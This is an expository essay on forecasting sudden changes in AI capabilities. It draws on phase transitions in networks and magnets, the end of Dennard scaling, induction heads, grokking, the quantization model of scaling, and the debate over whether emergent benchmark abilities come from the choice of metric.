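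The control parameter is the average degree c, the average number of links per node. Each link has two ends, so c is twice the number of links divided by the number of nodes. The order parameter S is the share of all nodes that belong to the largest cluster. To find S, consider a single node in a network of n nodes. It has a link to any particular other node with probability c/n. It stays outside the largest cluster only if it has no link to any of the Sn nodes inside, which has probability (1 − c/n)^(Sn), or e^(−cS) when n is large. The share of nodes outside is also 1 − S, so

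S = 1 − e^(−cS)

*The structure and function of complex networks* reaches the same equation by averaging over the number of neighbours a node can have.

S = 0 always solves the equation. *A tutorial on networks in social systems* (2023) finds the other solution by plotting both sides against S. The left side is a straight line with slope 1. The right side is a curve that leaves zero with slope c and then flattens. If c is 1 or less, the curve never rises above the line. If c is greater than 1, the curve starts above the line and must cross it further along, which gives the other solution. The critical value is therefore c = 1, which in this network means 500,000 links.

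| Year | Links | Average degree c | Nodes with at least one link | Largest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125,000 | 0.25 | 22% | about 14 nodes |
| 1 | 250,000 | 0.5 | 39% | about 35 nodes |
| 2 | 500,000 | 1 | 63% | about 10,000 nodes (1%) |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 86% | about 797,000 nodes (80%) |

(The equation describes an infinitely large network, in which S is zero up to c = 1. The first two cluster sizes are estimates from the expected number of small clusters of each size. The third uses the result that the largest cluster at the critical point has on the order of n^(2/3) nodes.)

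Most of the change comes soon after the critical point. The largest cluster holds about 11% of the nodes one month later, 30% after three months and 52% after six. Just above c = 1, S is close to 2(c − 1), and each new link raises c by 2/n, so each link adds about four nodes to the largest cluster on average. A chart of links shows nothing unusual at the 500,001st link. The share of nodes with at least one link, which might seem to measure how connected the network is, also rises smoothly, because it equals 1 − e^(−c) and has no critical value. Charts of AI compute, chips and spending likewise plot inputs, so they can stay straight whatever happens inside the systems.

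### A measure that barely responds

Plotting an outcome instead of an input may not help. The best-understood example is the Ising magnet on a square grid, in which each unit responds only to its four neighbours. McCoy and Maillard (2012), in *The importance of the Ising model*, recount that Lars Onsager solved the model's free energy in 1944 and announced a formula for its magnetisation in 1949, which C. N. Yang proved in 1952. If K is the strength of the influence between two neighbours, the magnetisation is

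m = (1 − 1/sinh⁴(2K))^(1/8)

above the critical point and zero below it. The critical point is where sinh(2K) = 1, or K ≈ 0.44.

The energy of this magnet depends only on how many neighbouring pairs agree. *Combinatorial formulation of Ising model revisited* derives the exact energy at every temperature, from which one can work out the share of agreeing pairs:

| K relative to its critical value | Neighbouring pairs that agree | Magnetisation m |
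|---|---|---|
| 10% below | 77% | 0 |
| 5% below | 80% | 0 |
| 1% below | 84% | 0 |
| At the critical point | 85% | 0 |
| 1% above | 87% | 0.69 |
| 5% above | 90% | 0.83 |
| 10% above | 92% | 0.89 |

Magnetisation rises from zero to 0.69 as K increases by 1%, while agreement between neighbours rises by less than two percentage points. Below the critical point, neighbours already agree most of the time, but in patches, with as many patches pointing one way as the other. The sharp change is in whether units very far apart agree. Below the critical point, the correlation between two units falls exponentially with distance. At the critical point, it falls so slowly that it is still 0.2 between units a hundred diagonal steps apart, according to a formula given by McCoy and Maillard. Above the critical point, some correlation remains at any distance. The energy depends only on adjacent pairs, so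 it reflects very little of this change.

The transition does show up in the slope of the energy, which becomes infinite at the critical point, but only logarithmically. Each time the distance to the critical point shrinks tenfold, the slope increases by the same amount. Someone who measured agreement at intervals of 5% in K would see it rise by 3.2, 4.9, 4.6 and 2.5 percentage points, which looks like the middle of a gentle S-curve. To detect the infinite slope, they would have to know where the critical point is and take measurements extremely close together around it.

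Sometimes even the slope doesn't change sharply. McKenzie describes a transition in very thin superfluids, superconductors and certain flat magnets at which the stiffness of the ordered state (its resistance to being twisted) drops abruptly to zero, while the specific heat, which is the slope of the energy against temperature, remains continuous. A laboratory that measured only heat could miss the jump in stiffness. A total can also hide many small transitions that happen at different times, as may be the case with a language model's loss.

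### One line through several technologies

The number of transistors on leading chips kept doubling about every two years through the mid-2000s, but clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, did not keep up. Intel's processors went from around 30 megahertz in 1990 to 1 gigahertz in 2000 and 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. Ten years later, its fastest desktop processors ran at a little over 4 gigahertz, when at the pace of the 1990s they would have passed 100 gigahertz.

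The reason was heat. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when every part of a transistor shrinks in proportion. The power that a given area of chip uses is roughly

P = N · C · V² · f

where N is the number of transistors, C the electrical capacitance of each, V the voltage and f the clock speed. If every length shrinks by a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance and voltage each fall by a factor of 1.4, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. The changes cancel, since 2 × (1/1.4) × (1/1.4²) × 1.4 is about 1, so each generation of chips was faster and no hotter.

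Dennard scaling ended when engineers could no longer lower the voltage in proportion to transistor size, because low-voltage transistors leak too much current when switched off. With the voltage fixed, the same calculation gives 2 × (1/1.4) × 1.4 = 2, so the heat from each square millimetre would double with every generation. Keeping the clock speed constant too reduces the increase to a factor of 1.4. Manufacturers therefore used the extra transistors to put several processors, called cores, on one chip.

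Until then, an old program ran faster on each new chip without being changed. Afterwards, extra transistors made it much faster only if programmers could split its work into parts that run at the same time. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, 16 cores make the program 1/(0.1 + 0.9/16) = 6.4 times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. Neural networks gained much more, since training them consists largely of multiplications that can run in parallel.

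The end of Dennard scaling was not a phase transition, because no large group of interacting units crossed a critical value. The same is true of the replacement of one leading AI chip by the next. But a forecaster in 2000 who extended the trend in transistor counts would have predicted those counts correctly while badly misjudging the speed of an ordinary program. A separate chart of clock speeds would have shown the change within a few years.

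### Too few points

Even a chart of the right quantity can miss a transition that falls between two measurements. Suppose the control parameter doubles in a time T, and the change takes place while it grows by a small fraction w. The change then lasts

T · log₂(1 + w) ≈ 1.44 · w · T

so faster growth in the control parameter leaves less time in which to observe the transition. If some AI ability depended on training compute and appeared over a 10% range of it, a developer scaling up at the largest models' doubling time of 5.8 months would pass through the whole range in 24 days, while METR's series gains a point only when there is a new model to test.

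Larger systems make this worse because their transitions are sharper. In the random network, the biggest clusters merge into one in a critical region. *Critical behavior of two-choice rules* (Hoagland and Durrett, 2023) gives the width of this region as proportional to n^(−1/3), where n is the number of nodes. For a million nodes, the width is about 1% of the number of links, which takes five days to add if links double every year. For a billion nodes, the width is 0.1%, which takes about half a day.

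Sparse measurements can also make it look as if there was a trend when there wasn't. The largest cluster had 14 nodes at the start and 797,000 three years later. Someone with only those two measurements could connect them with a straight line on a logarithmic plot and conclude that the cluster grew 38-fold every year. They would estimate about 540 nodes after the first year, when there were 35. Any two points fit a straight line, and a third halfway between them may not reveal the error if the measurements are noisy.

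### When the transition shows

A transition is easy to see when the plotted quantity is the order parameter, or jumps along with it, and the points are close together. On a weekly chart, the share of nodes in the largest cluster would be almost zero for two years, then rise from 1% to 11% within a month of the critical point.

First-order transitions are harder to hide than continuous ones because several quantities jump together. When water boils, its density, entropy and energy all jump. Heating a kilogram of water from 0°C to 100°C takes about 420 kilojoules, and turning it into steam at 100°C takes another 2,260. A plot of energy against temperature therefore has a large jump at the boiling point, whereas the Ising magnet's energy hardly shows its transition. But if a steady heater boils the water and the chart shows energy supplied against time, the line is straight again. The boiling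 then shows up only in the temperature, which stops rising until all the liquid is gone.

Some quantities rise sharply as a continuous transition approaches. In the random network, the average size of the cluster that a randomly chosen node belongs to is 1/(1 − c) below the critical point. It is 1.3 at the start and 2 after a year, then reaches 10 at c = 0.9 and 20 at c = 0.95, less than a month before the critical point. At that stage, the largest cluster still holds only about a thousandth of the nodes. A forecaster tracking this average would have some warning, but would need a theory of the network to know to track it.

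### A jump that turned out to be continuous

Frequent measurements of the order parameter can reveal a transition without showing what kind it is. The best-known example comes from a small change to the random network. In 2000 the computer scientist Dimitris Achlioptas asked what would happen if each step offered two random links and a rule determined which one to add. The product rule multiplies the sizes of the two clusters that each link would join, and adds the link with the smaller product. This slows the growth of any one large cluster, so many medium-sized clusters build up and then merge very quickly.

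In 2009 Achlioptas, Raissa D'Souza and Joel Spencer claimed in *Science* to have "conclusive numerical evidence" that the transition under this rule was discontinuous, an effect they called explosive percolation. Their simulations suggested that in a network of n nodes, the largest cluster grows from at most √n nodes to at least half of all nodes while at most 2n^(2/3) links are added. For a million nodes, that is growth from 1,000 to 500,000 with 20,000 added links, or 0.02 per node. For a billion nodes the figure would be 0.002, and it would keep shrinking towards zero as the network grew. In the ordinary random network, it takes about 0.19 links per node for the largest cluster to grow from the critical point to half of all nodes, whatever the network's size.

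The first strong challenge came from da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010), in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*. They studied a closely related rule, which picks two random nodes for each end of the new link and uses the one in the smaller cluster. Just above the critical value c₀, they found

S ∝ (c − c₀)^0.0555

The exponent is 1 in the ordinary network, and a value as small as 0.0555 makes the rise far steeper. With a million nodes, each link raises c by 0.000002. According to the formula, S one link past the critical point is already 55% of its value 50,000 links past it, where c is 0.1 higher than at the critical point. Random fluctuations blur this in a real simulation, but you couldn't distinguish such a curve from a jump in any simulation of that size. Giving the rule more nodes to choose from makes the curve steeper still. Hoagland and Durrett list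 exponents of 0.0104 for three nodes at each end and 0.0024 for four.

In *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous*, Riordan and Warnke (2011) proved that the transition is continuous for the product rule itself. They criticised the calculation by da Costa and colleagues for assuming continuity at the outset. Their own theorem does not assume this, and it covers every rule that chooses among a fixed number of random nodes at each step.

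The proof starts from the fact that one link can add many nodes to a cluster only if it joins clusters that are already large. Just before a jump, then, a sizeable share of all nodes would have to be in large clusters, none of which was yet a giant. Riordan and Warnke show that such a stock of clusters cannot build up:

- Suppose a fixed share of the nodes is in clusters of at least k nodes. In a fixed fraction of steps, all the nodes on offer come from these clusters, and the rule has to merge two of them whichever link it chooses. There are at most n/k such clusters, so a giant one forms within some multiple of n/k steps.
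- Over that many steps, a fixed fraction of the clusters with roughly k nodes never come up in the random draw. If clusters of about that size hold a sizeable share of the nodes at any time before the critical point, some of that share is still there when the critical point arrives.
- The shares cannot add up to more than 100%, so only a limited number of size ranges can ever hold a sizeable share. When k is large enough, clusters of about k nodes hold almost nothing.

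The nodes needed for a jump would therefore have to be in clusters many times larger than k. But it follows from the first step that clusters that large would have merged into a giant cluster before the supposed critical point, which is a contradiction.

Hoagland and Durrett point out that the argument works by contradiction, so it gives little information about how steep the rise is. Riordan and Warnke also could not show that the product rule approaches a single limiting curve as the network grows, only that any such curve has no jump at the critical point. The simulations correctly showed an extremely abrupt change in the networks people could simulate, and the theorem doesn't contradict that. The mistake was to extend the pattern to infinite size. Comparing different sizes had worked well for the early universe, but with an exponent of 0.0555, the same comparison would give the right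 answer only for networks far larger than any computer can hold.

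## Sudden changes inside a language model while its loss falls smoothly

A language model's loss is an average over millions of separate predictions, so it can fall steadily while some of those predictions change suddenly. Developers train the model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and score each prediction as −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At p = 50% the loss on that token is 0.69 nats, and at p = 5% it is 3.0 nats.

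### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, in the amount of training data and in compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. For N parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and D training tokens, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives their estimates as

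L ∝ N^(−0.076) and L ∝ D^(−0.095)

Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, and doubling the data cuts it by about 6%, as long as the other quantity isn't the bottleneck. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token of data, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can increase one only by reducing the other. Kaplan and colleagues advised using most of any extra compute for larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla used the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher and outperformed it.

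Later accounts add a floor. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the law as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C can stand for size, data or compute and L∞ is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. The exponent α differs between experimental regimes, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model and not as a universal theorem.

The law is still useful for planning training runs, but it is less useful for predicting what a model can do. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested how much information the averaging loses. They trained a small network to use the first 20% of a language model's training run to forecast the model's accuracy on various tasks for the rest of the run. On eight of the ten benchmarks they list, the network's forecasts were worse when it was given the average prediction quality than when it was given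 no such information. Giving it the separate probabilities for 256,000 tokens improved its forecasts on all ten.

### Induction heads

The best-documented sudden change inside language models involves a small circuit called an induction head. Most language models are transformers, which process text in layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes how two heads in different layers work together to continue a repeated pattern.

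Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. The first head has already attached to each token a record of the token before it, so "Dursley" carries the record "Mrs". The second head, called the induction head, searches for earlier tokens with that record, finds "Dursley" and raises the probability that it comes next. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the network hasn't simply memorised common phrases. The mechanism normally needs at least two layers, because the second head uses the first head's output.

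Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning, or how well a model uses earlier text to predict what comes next, by how much lower its loss is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. At first the difference was below 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through a large model's training, it rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. At that level, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period. The final difference was about the same for a two-layer model as for one with 13 billion parameters. Larger models predict better, but most of their advantage appears within the first ten tokens of a text.

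This change appears on the loss curve as a small bump, where the loss briefly falls more steeply. Olsson and colleagues note that the curve's slope flattens steadily everywhere else in training. One-layer models have neither the bump nor the jump in in-context learning.

Most abilities would change the average loss much less than induction heads do. If a model suddenly learned a kind of arithmetic that affects one token in 100,000, and its loss on those tokens fell by 5 nats, the average would fall by 0.00005 nats, which is too little to notice on a chart. Induction heads leave a visible bump because repetition is common in ordinary text.

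Timing alone does not prove that the heads cause the improvement, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. When they changed the architecture so that a single layer could carry out the whole procedure, one-layer models showed the jump too, and two-layer models showed it earlier. When they removed the induction heads from small models made only of attention layers, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They did not run this removal test on their large models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar tests on an artificial prediction task. Without induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters did no better than chance. A 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so it presumably had some other mechanism. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

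Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, showed that one can estimate the moment of change before training starts. Let B be the batch size, the number of text sequences the model processes before each update of its parameters, and let C now be the number of tokens in each sequence. The heads begin to form after about

574,000 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

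tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens this gives 46 million tokens, and with 512 such sequences it gives about 410 million. Model size does not appear in the formula because it made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986.

But the formula may not carry over to other training set-ups. For the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which processed about a million tokens per update in sequences of 8,192, it gives roughly 375 million tokens. Olsson and colleagues observed the change at 1 to 3 billion. This gap doesn't clearly refute the formula, because the two groups used different texts and dated the change differently, and Olsson and colleagues were still raising the learning rate over the first 1.5 billion tokens. But it does suggest that the formula's constant factor needs refitting for each set-up.

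### Grokking

Induction heads appear early in training, but in grokking, a network starts to generalise long after its training performance has stopped improving. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small, artificially generated datasets. Some networks fitted their training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on new ones, and only much later reached perfect accuracy on the new ones too.

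To find out what happens during the delay, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113, where numbers return to 0 after 112, like the hours on a clock. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose to nearly 100%.

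The trained network adds angles instead of numbers. It converts a and b to the angles 2πka/113 and 2πkb/113 for a chosen whole number k, adds them, and scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

This score equals 1 only for the correct answer, but the best wrong answers score 0.998, which is too close for the network to choose reliably. The network therefore adds up the scores for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A wrong answer that scores well at one value scores worse at others, so the correct answer has the highest total by a clear margin.

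Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five values, they could measure how much of this method was already in place in earlier versions of the network. They call such quantities progress measures. Restricted loss measures how well the network does with only the parts of its output that belong to the five values. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after exactly those parts are removed, which shows how well the network can still do by memorising.

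| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | falls | high | falls | high |
| 1,400–9,400 | low and flat | high and flat | rises | starts to fall |
| 9,400–14,000 | low | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

During the 8,000 epochs in the middle row, the network gradually replaces memorised answers with the general method, but the ordinary loss curves don't reveal this. The change is driven by weight decay, which shrinks the parameters a little at every step and so favours solutions that need smaller ones. Test loss drops suddenly only after the general method is in place, when weight decay removes the memorised answers that were interfering with it. Since loss drops as accuracy rises, all-or-nothing marking of answers can't be the whole explanation.

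In principle, someone watching restricted and excluded loss would have had thousands of epochs of warning. But Nanda and colleagues knew which five values to track only because they had already analysed the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, says that researchers usually derive such a measure from the completed mechanism and then apply it to earlier versions of the network. A rise in the measure also doesn't show when the change will happen, and Nanda and colleagues write that they lack any general notion of a critical point that would let them predict this.

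Grokking is encouraging for advance detection only because it shows that a sudden change in behaviour can have a long, measurable build-up. To use that build-up as a warning, researchers would need to know the mechanism beforehand, perhaps from a smaller model that had already gone through the same change. Induction heads come closer to meeting this requirement, because researchers can now look for them in any new model, but they give little warning. Aoyama and colleagues found that the heads' attention to the right token rose abruptly only slightly before the model's ability to complete repeated pairs.

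How often large models grok is a separate question, because the delay depends heavily on the set-up. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar constraint, and with enough training data the gap between training and test loss disappeared. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) shows that grokking can be produced on images, language and molecules, and eliminated on the arithmetic tasks where it first appeared. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports it even in linear regression, which has no circuits to assemble. A late jump in test accuracy is therefore not enough by itself to show that a network has reorganised internally.

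### How sudden steps can add up to a smooth curve

If models acquire many abilities suddenly, the smoothness of the total loss needs an explanation. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model learns a long list of separate skills, which they call quanta. In their model each skill is all-or-nothing, and networks learn the most frequently used skills first. The frequency of use falls as a power of a skill's place k in the list:

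p(k) = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over all k, which makes the frequencies add up to 1. Each prediction depends on one skill, and its loss is b before the network has learned that skill and a afterwards. A network that has learned the first n skills still has the higher loss on every prediction that needs a later one, so its average loss is

L(n) = a + (b − a) · [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

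For large n, an integral gives a good approximation to the sum. The area under k^(−(α+1)) from n to infinity is n^(−α)/α, so

L(n) ≈ a + (b − a) · n^(−α) / (α · ζ(α+1))

The loss above the floor a is therefore proportional to n^(−α), which is a power law. With α = 0.3, doubling the number of skills multiplies the remaining loss by 2^(−0.3) = 0.81, a cut of about 19%. The effect of a single skill shrinks quickly:

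| Skills learned | Share of predictions that use the next skill | Remaining loss (share of b − a) | Cut in remaining loss from the next skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1% | 42% | 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.063% | 21% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.0032% | 11% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 0.00016% | 5% | 0.003% |

The last column is close to α/n. After the model has learned a thousand skills, learning the next one removes 0.03% of the remaining loss, even though the predictions that depend on that skill improve from b to a in one step.

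Michaud and colleagues assume that each skill takes up the same amount of a network's capacity, so the number of skills learned is proportional to the number of parameters, N, and loss falls with exponent α. They also assume that a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn a skill. The last skill learned is the one for which D · p(n) just reaches that number, so n grows as D^(1/(α+1)) and the exponent for data is only α/(α+1). At α = 0.3 this is 0.23, so doubling the data would cut the remaining loss by about 15%.

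In principle, the same reasoning could be used to forecast the scale at which a network gains a particular ability. At α = 0.3, a skill that is ten times rarer in the training text sits about six times further down the list, so a network would need about six times the parameters or ten times the data to learn it. Michaud and colleagues suggest such forecasts, but they would require an estimate of how often the skill helps predict text, even when no model has the skill yet.

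The shape of the total curve can't show whether the steps are sudden. If each skill were learned gradually, over the same proportional range of n, the loss would usually still fall as n^(−α), because the exponent comes from the skills' frequencies. If each skill were half as common as the one before it, the remaining loss would halve with every skill, and the curve would not be a power law even if the steps were sudden. Testing the model therefore requires looking at separate predictions.

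### Evidence for the model and against it

Michaud and colleagues first built a dataset that fits their assumptions. In each of its 500 subtasks, the model had to determine whether three particular positions in a string of 100 bits contained an odd or an even number of ones. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly, roughly as the theory predicts. This shows that the mechanism can work if the data have the right structure.

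The evidence from real language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues measured a size exponent of 0.083 across six models from Pythia, a family of open models, but a seventh, larger model did not fit the line. The loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size. On most tokens it fell at several sizes, and they suggest that predicting these tokens requires several skills at once. This could be right, but it also makes their theory hard to refute, since enough small steps can imitate any gradual curve. Some of the sharp drops could also be noise, because the study had only one training run at each size.

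They also tried to count the skills directly. Using the smallest Pythia model, they grouped 10,000 tokens by which parameters mattered for predicting each one, and treated each group as a skill. Group size should have fallen with rank at a slope of about −1.08, but they measured −1.24. They consider the two compatible because they put the method's uncertainty at 0.2 or more. Even an uncertainty of 0.2 allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44, so doubling the number of skills could cut the remaining loss by anything from 3% to 26%.

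The quantization model also predicts exponents that don't match measurements. If the size exponent is 0.076, as Kaplan and colleagues estimated, the data exponent should be 0.076/1.076 = 0.071. They measured 0.095, which is larger than the size exponent when it should have been smaller. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model usually underestimates the exponent for the number of training steps too. The paper's alternative, in which skills are learned one after another, makes the size and training-step exponents equal. This comes closer to published results, though it also fails in some cases.

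Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete, and they concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) also treats skills as separate, but suggests that networks learn them gradually and in parallel. The total loss can fall smoothly in either case. Gradual learning would give forecasters much more warning, because a half-learned skill would already show up in the predictions that depend on it.

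### Whether these are phase transitions

Olsson and colleagues compare the formation of induction heads to ice melting, and Aoyama and colleagues use "emergence", "phase change" and "phase transition" interchangeably. In the strict sense, a phase transition requires a control parameter with a critical value and a change that sharpens as the system grows. Training time is a poor control parameter because the data and architecture usually stay fixed during training while the network moves towards a state that depends on them. A sudden rise during training can therefore be an S-curve, like the growth of a small imbalance in the magnet at a fixed β of 1.1.

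The training data are a better place to look for a critical value. Aoyama and colleagues found that no induction heads formed when sequences had 16 tokens or fewer, or when only 30% of the sequences contained a naturally repeated pair of tokens. In artificial data, they found a boundary between datasets that produce induction heads and datasets that don't, based on how often pairs repeat and how reliably the first token predicts the second. The boundary looks like a critical value, but they mapped it with a single two-layer model of 50 million parameters, so their results don't show whether it sharpens with model size. A similar candidate in grokking research is the "critical dataset size", which *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) lists among the early explanations of grokking.

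*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracks vocabulary statistics in a small model's output and identifies a distinct turning point early in training that does not appear in the training or validation loss. This is good evidence that a model can reorganise without a visible change in its average loss. It does not establish a critical point, which would require comparing models of different sizes.

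The finding that induction heads form at the same point in small and large models doesn't show whether their formation is a strict phase transition either. If parameters correspond to the magnet's units, a strict transition should occur over an ever narrower range of its control parameter as models grow. Testing this requires the width of the change, but the formula of Aoyama and colleagues gives only its starting point.

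In larger models, the measurements are often too sparse to show whether a change was sudden. Olsson and colleagues saved their large models only each time the number of training steps doubled. The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is one doubling, so it contains about one saved version of each model. They could see that the large models differed before and after the window, but could see little of how abruptly they changed. Among public models, Aoyama and colleagues found early enough checkpoints only in the Pythia family. The first public checkpoint of OLMo, another open series, comes after 4 billion tokens, when the induction heads have probably already formed.

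## When a jump in test scores is real and when the scoring makes it

A smooth loss curve can hide a sudden change inside a model, but a test score can also jump when the model has improved smoothly. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about how many of the jumps on language-model benchmarks happened this way.

### Emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models' results. They collected dozens of examples in which scores stayed near chance as training compute grew, then rose well above it. They called this pattern a phase transition.

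| Test | Smallest model clearly above chance | Parameters | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context (whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

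These thresholds are out of date, since the models date from 2020 to 2022. Even then, Wei and colleagues warned that better data or training could lower them. DeepMind's Gopher first beat chance on many MMLU subjects at 280 billion parameters, and its Chinchilla did so at 70 billion with about the same compute.

The Word in Context test shows why the pattern worried forecasters. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suspected that its architecture or training objective was at fault. Google then trained PaLM, which had the same general design, with about eight times the compute, and it did better than chance. Someone extending the earlier scores would have predicted that larger models would keep failing, and would have had a plausible explanation.

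### The metric argument

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring had produced many of these jumps. They start from the assumption that a model's loss per token on a task falls smoothly as the model grows. If the loss is ℓ, the probability of getting a token right is p = e^(−ℓ), which rises smoothly too. But many tests give credit only if every token of the answer is right. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is fully correct with probability

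p^n

For a 20-token answer, this gives:

| Probability that a token is correct | Expected number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 82% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, while the share of fully correct answers seems to rise suddenly. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent and use the formula as an approximation.

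A small test makes the rise look more sudden. At p = 0.80, a model answers 1.15% of questions correctly, so on a test of 50 questions it has a 56% chance of scoring zero and appearing unable to do the task at all. A wide gap between the sizes of the available models also makes the rise look more sudden.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under all-or-nothing marking, the ability to give correct four- and five-digit answers seemed to appear suddenly. When they re-marked the same answers by the number of edits needed to correct them, the improvement became smooth. When they added more test questions, every model scored above chance even under all-or-nothing marking.

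In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, at most 5 of the 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand. This would be weaker evidence that the scoring produced the jumps if most tasks used those two metrics anyway, although many BIG-Bench tasks have several scores. There are also some 88,000 possible curves (at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families), and a few would look abrupt by chance.

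Finally, the researchers created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly with network size. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to rebuild images seemed to emerge suddenly.

These experiments show that scoring can produce a jump and did so in several published cases, but they don't show that it always does. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI quotes Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". But the paper itself states that language models may still have emergent abilities.

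### How quickly the tokens have to improve

The metric argument also depends on how fast the loss on the task falls. Suppose it falls as a power of the number of parameters N, so that ℓ = a · N^(−k). Then

accuracy = e^(−n·a·N^(−k))

and taking logarithms twice gives

ln(−ln accuracy) = ln(n·a) − k · ln N

On a logarithmic size axis, the curve's steepness depends only on k. The length of the answer, n, appears only in the constant, so a longer answer moves the whole curve to the right without making it steeper.

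Krakauer and colleagues quote accuracies on three-digit addition of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. If the negative logarithm of accuracy is proportional to the parameter count raised to the power −k, the first step implies k = 0.78 and the second k = 0.93. Three rounded numbers can't establish a law, but the two values of k are close enough that one smooth power law could describe both the slow start and the apparent jump.

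However, both values are at least ten times the exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues estimated for ordinary text. The models' arithmetic improved far faster than their average loss, so a forecaster who knew only the average loss would still have missed the jump. Predicting it would have required measuring k on arithmetic, using small models and a test large enough to detect success rates below 1%.

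This also limits a more recent version of the argument. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models*, point out that loss doesn't determine which token a model will choose. A correct token with a probability of 28% may be the model's first choice or only its third. They therefore measured how often the correct token is among a model's top k choices (k is now a whole number), and call this share RBP_k. Across 24 models of widely different sizes S, they found

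−ln RBP_k ∝ S^(−α)

for k up to about 100. The probability of getting n tokens in a row right is then RBP_k^n, assuming independence again, which gives an S-curve like the one above. Yue and colleagues conclude that emergence is a predictable effect of a smooth law.

Their derivation explains the shape of the curve but not its abruptness. For the model's first choice, k = 1, they report an exponent below 0.1. With an exponent of 0.1, a success rate of 10% would rise to only 48% after a 100,000-fold increase in model size, which is roughly the range their models cover. On a logarithmic axis, longer answers only move the transition to larger models, though they write that longer answers sharpen it. A real jump within a tenfold increase in size requires a task on which models improve much faster than they do on general text.

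### When only a complete answer counts

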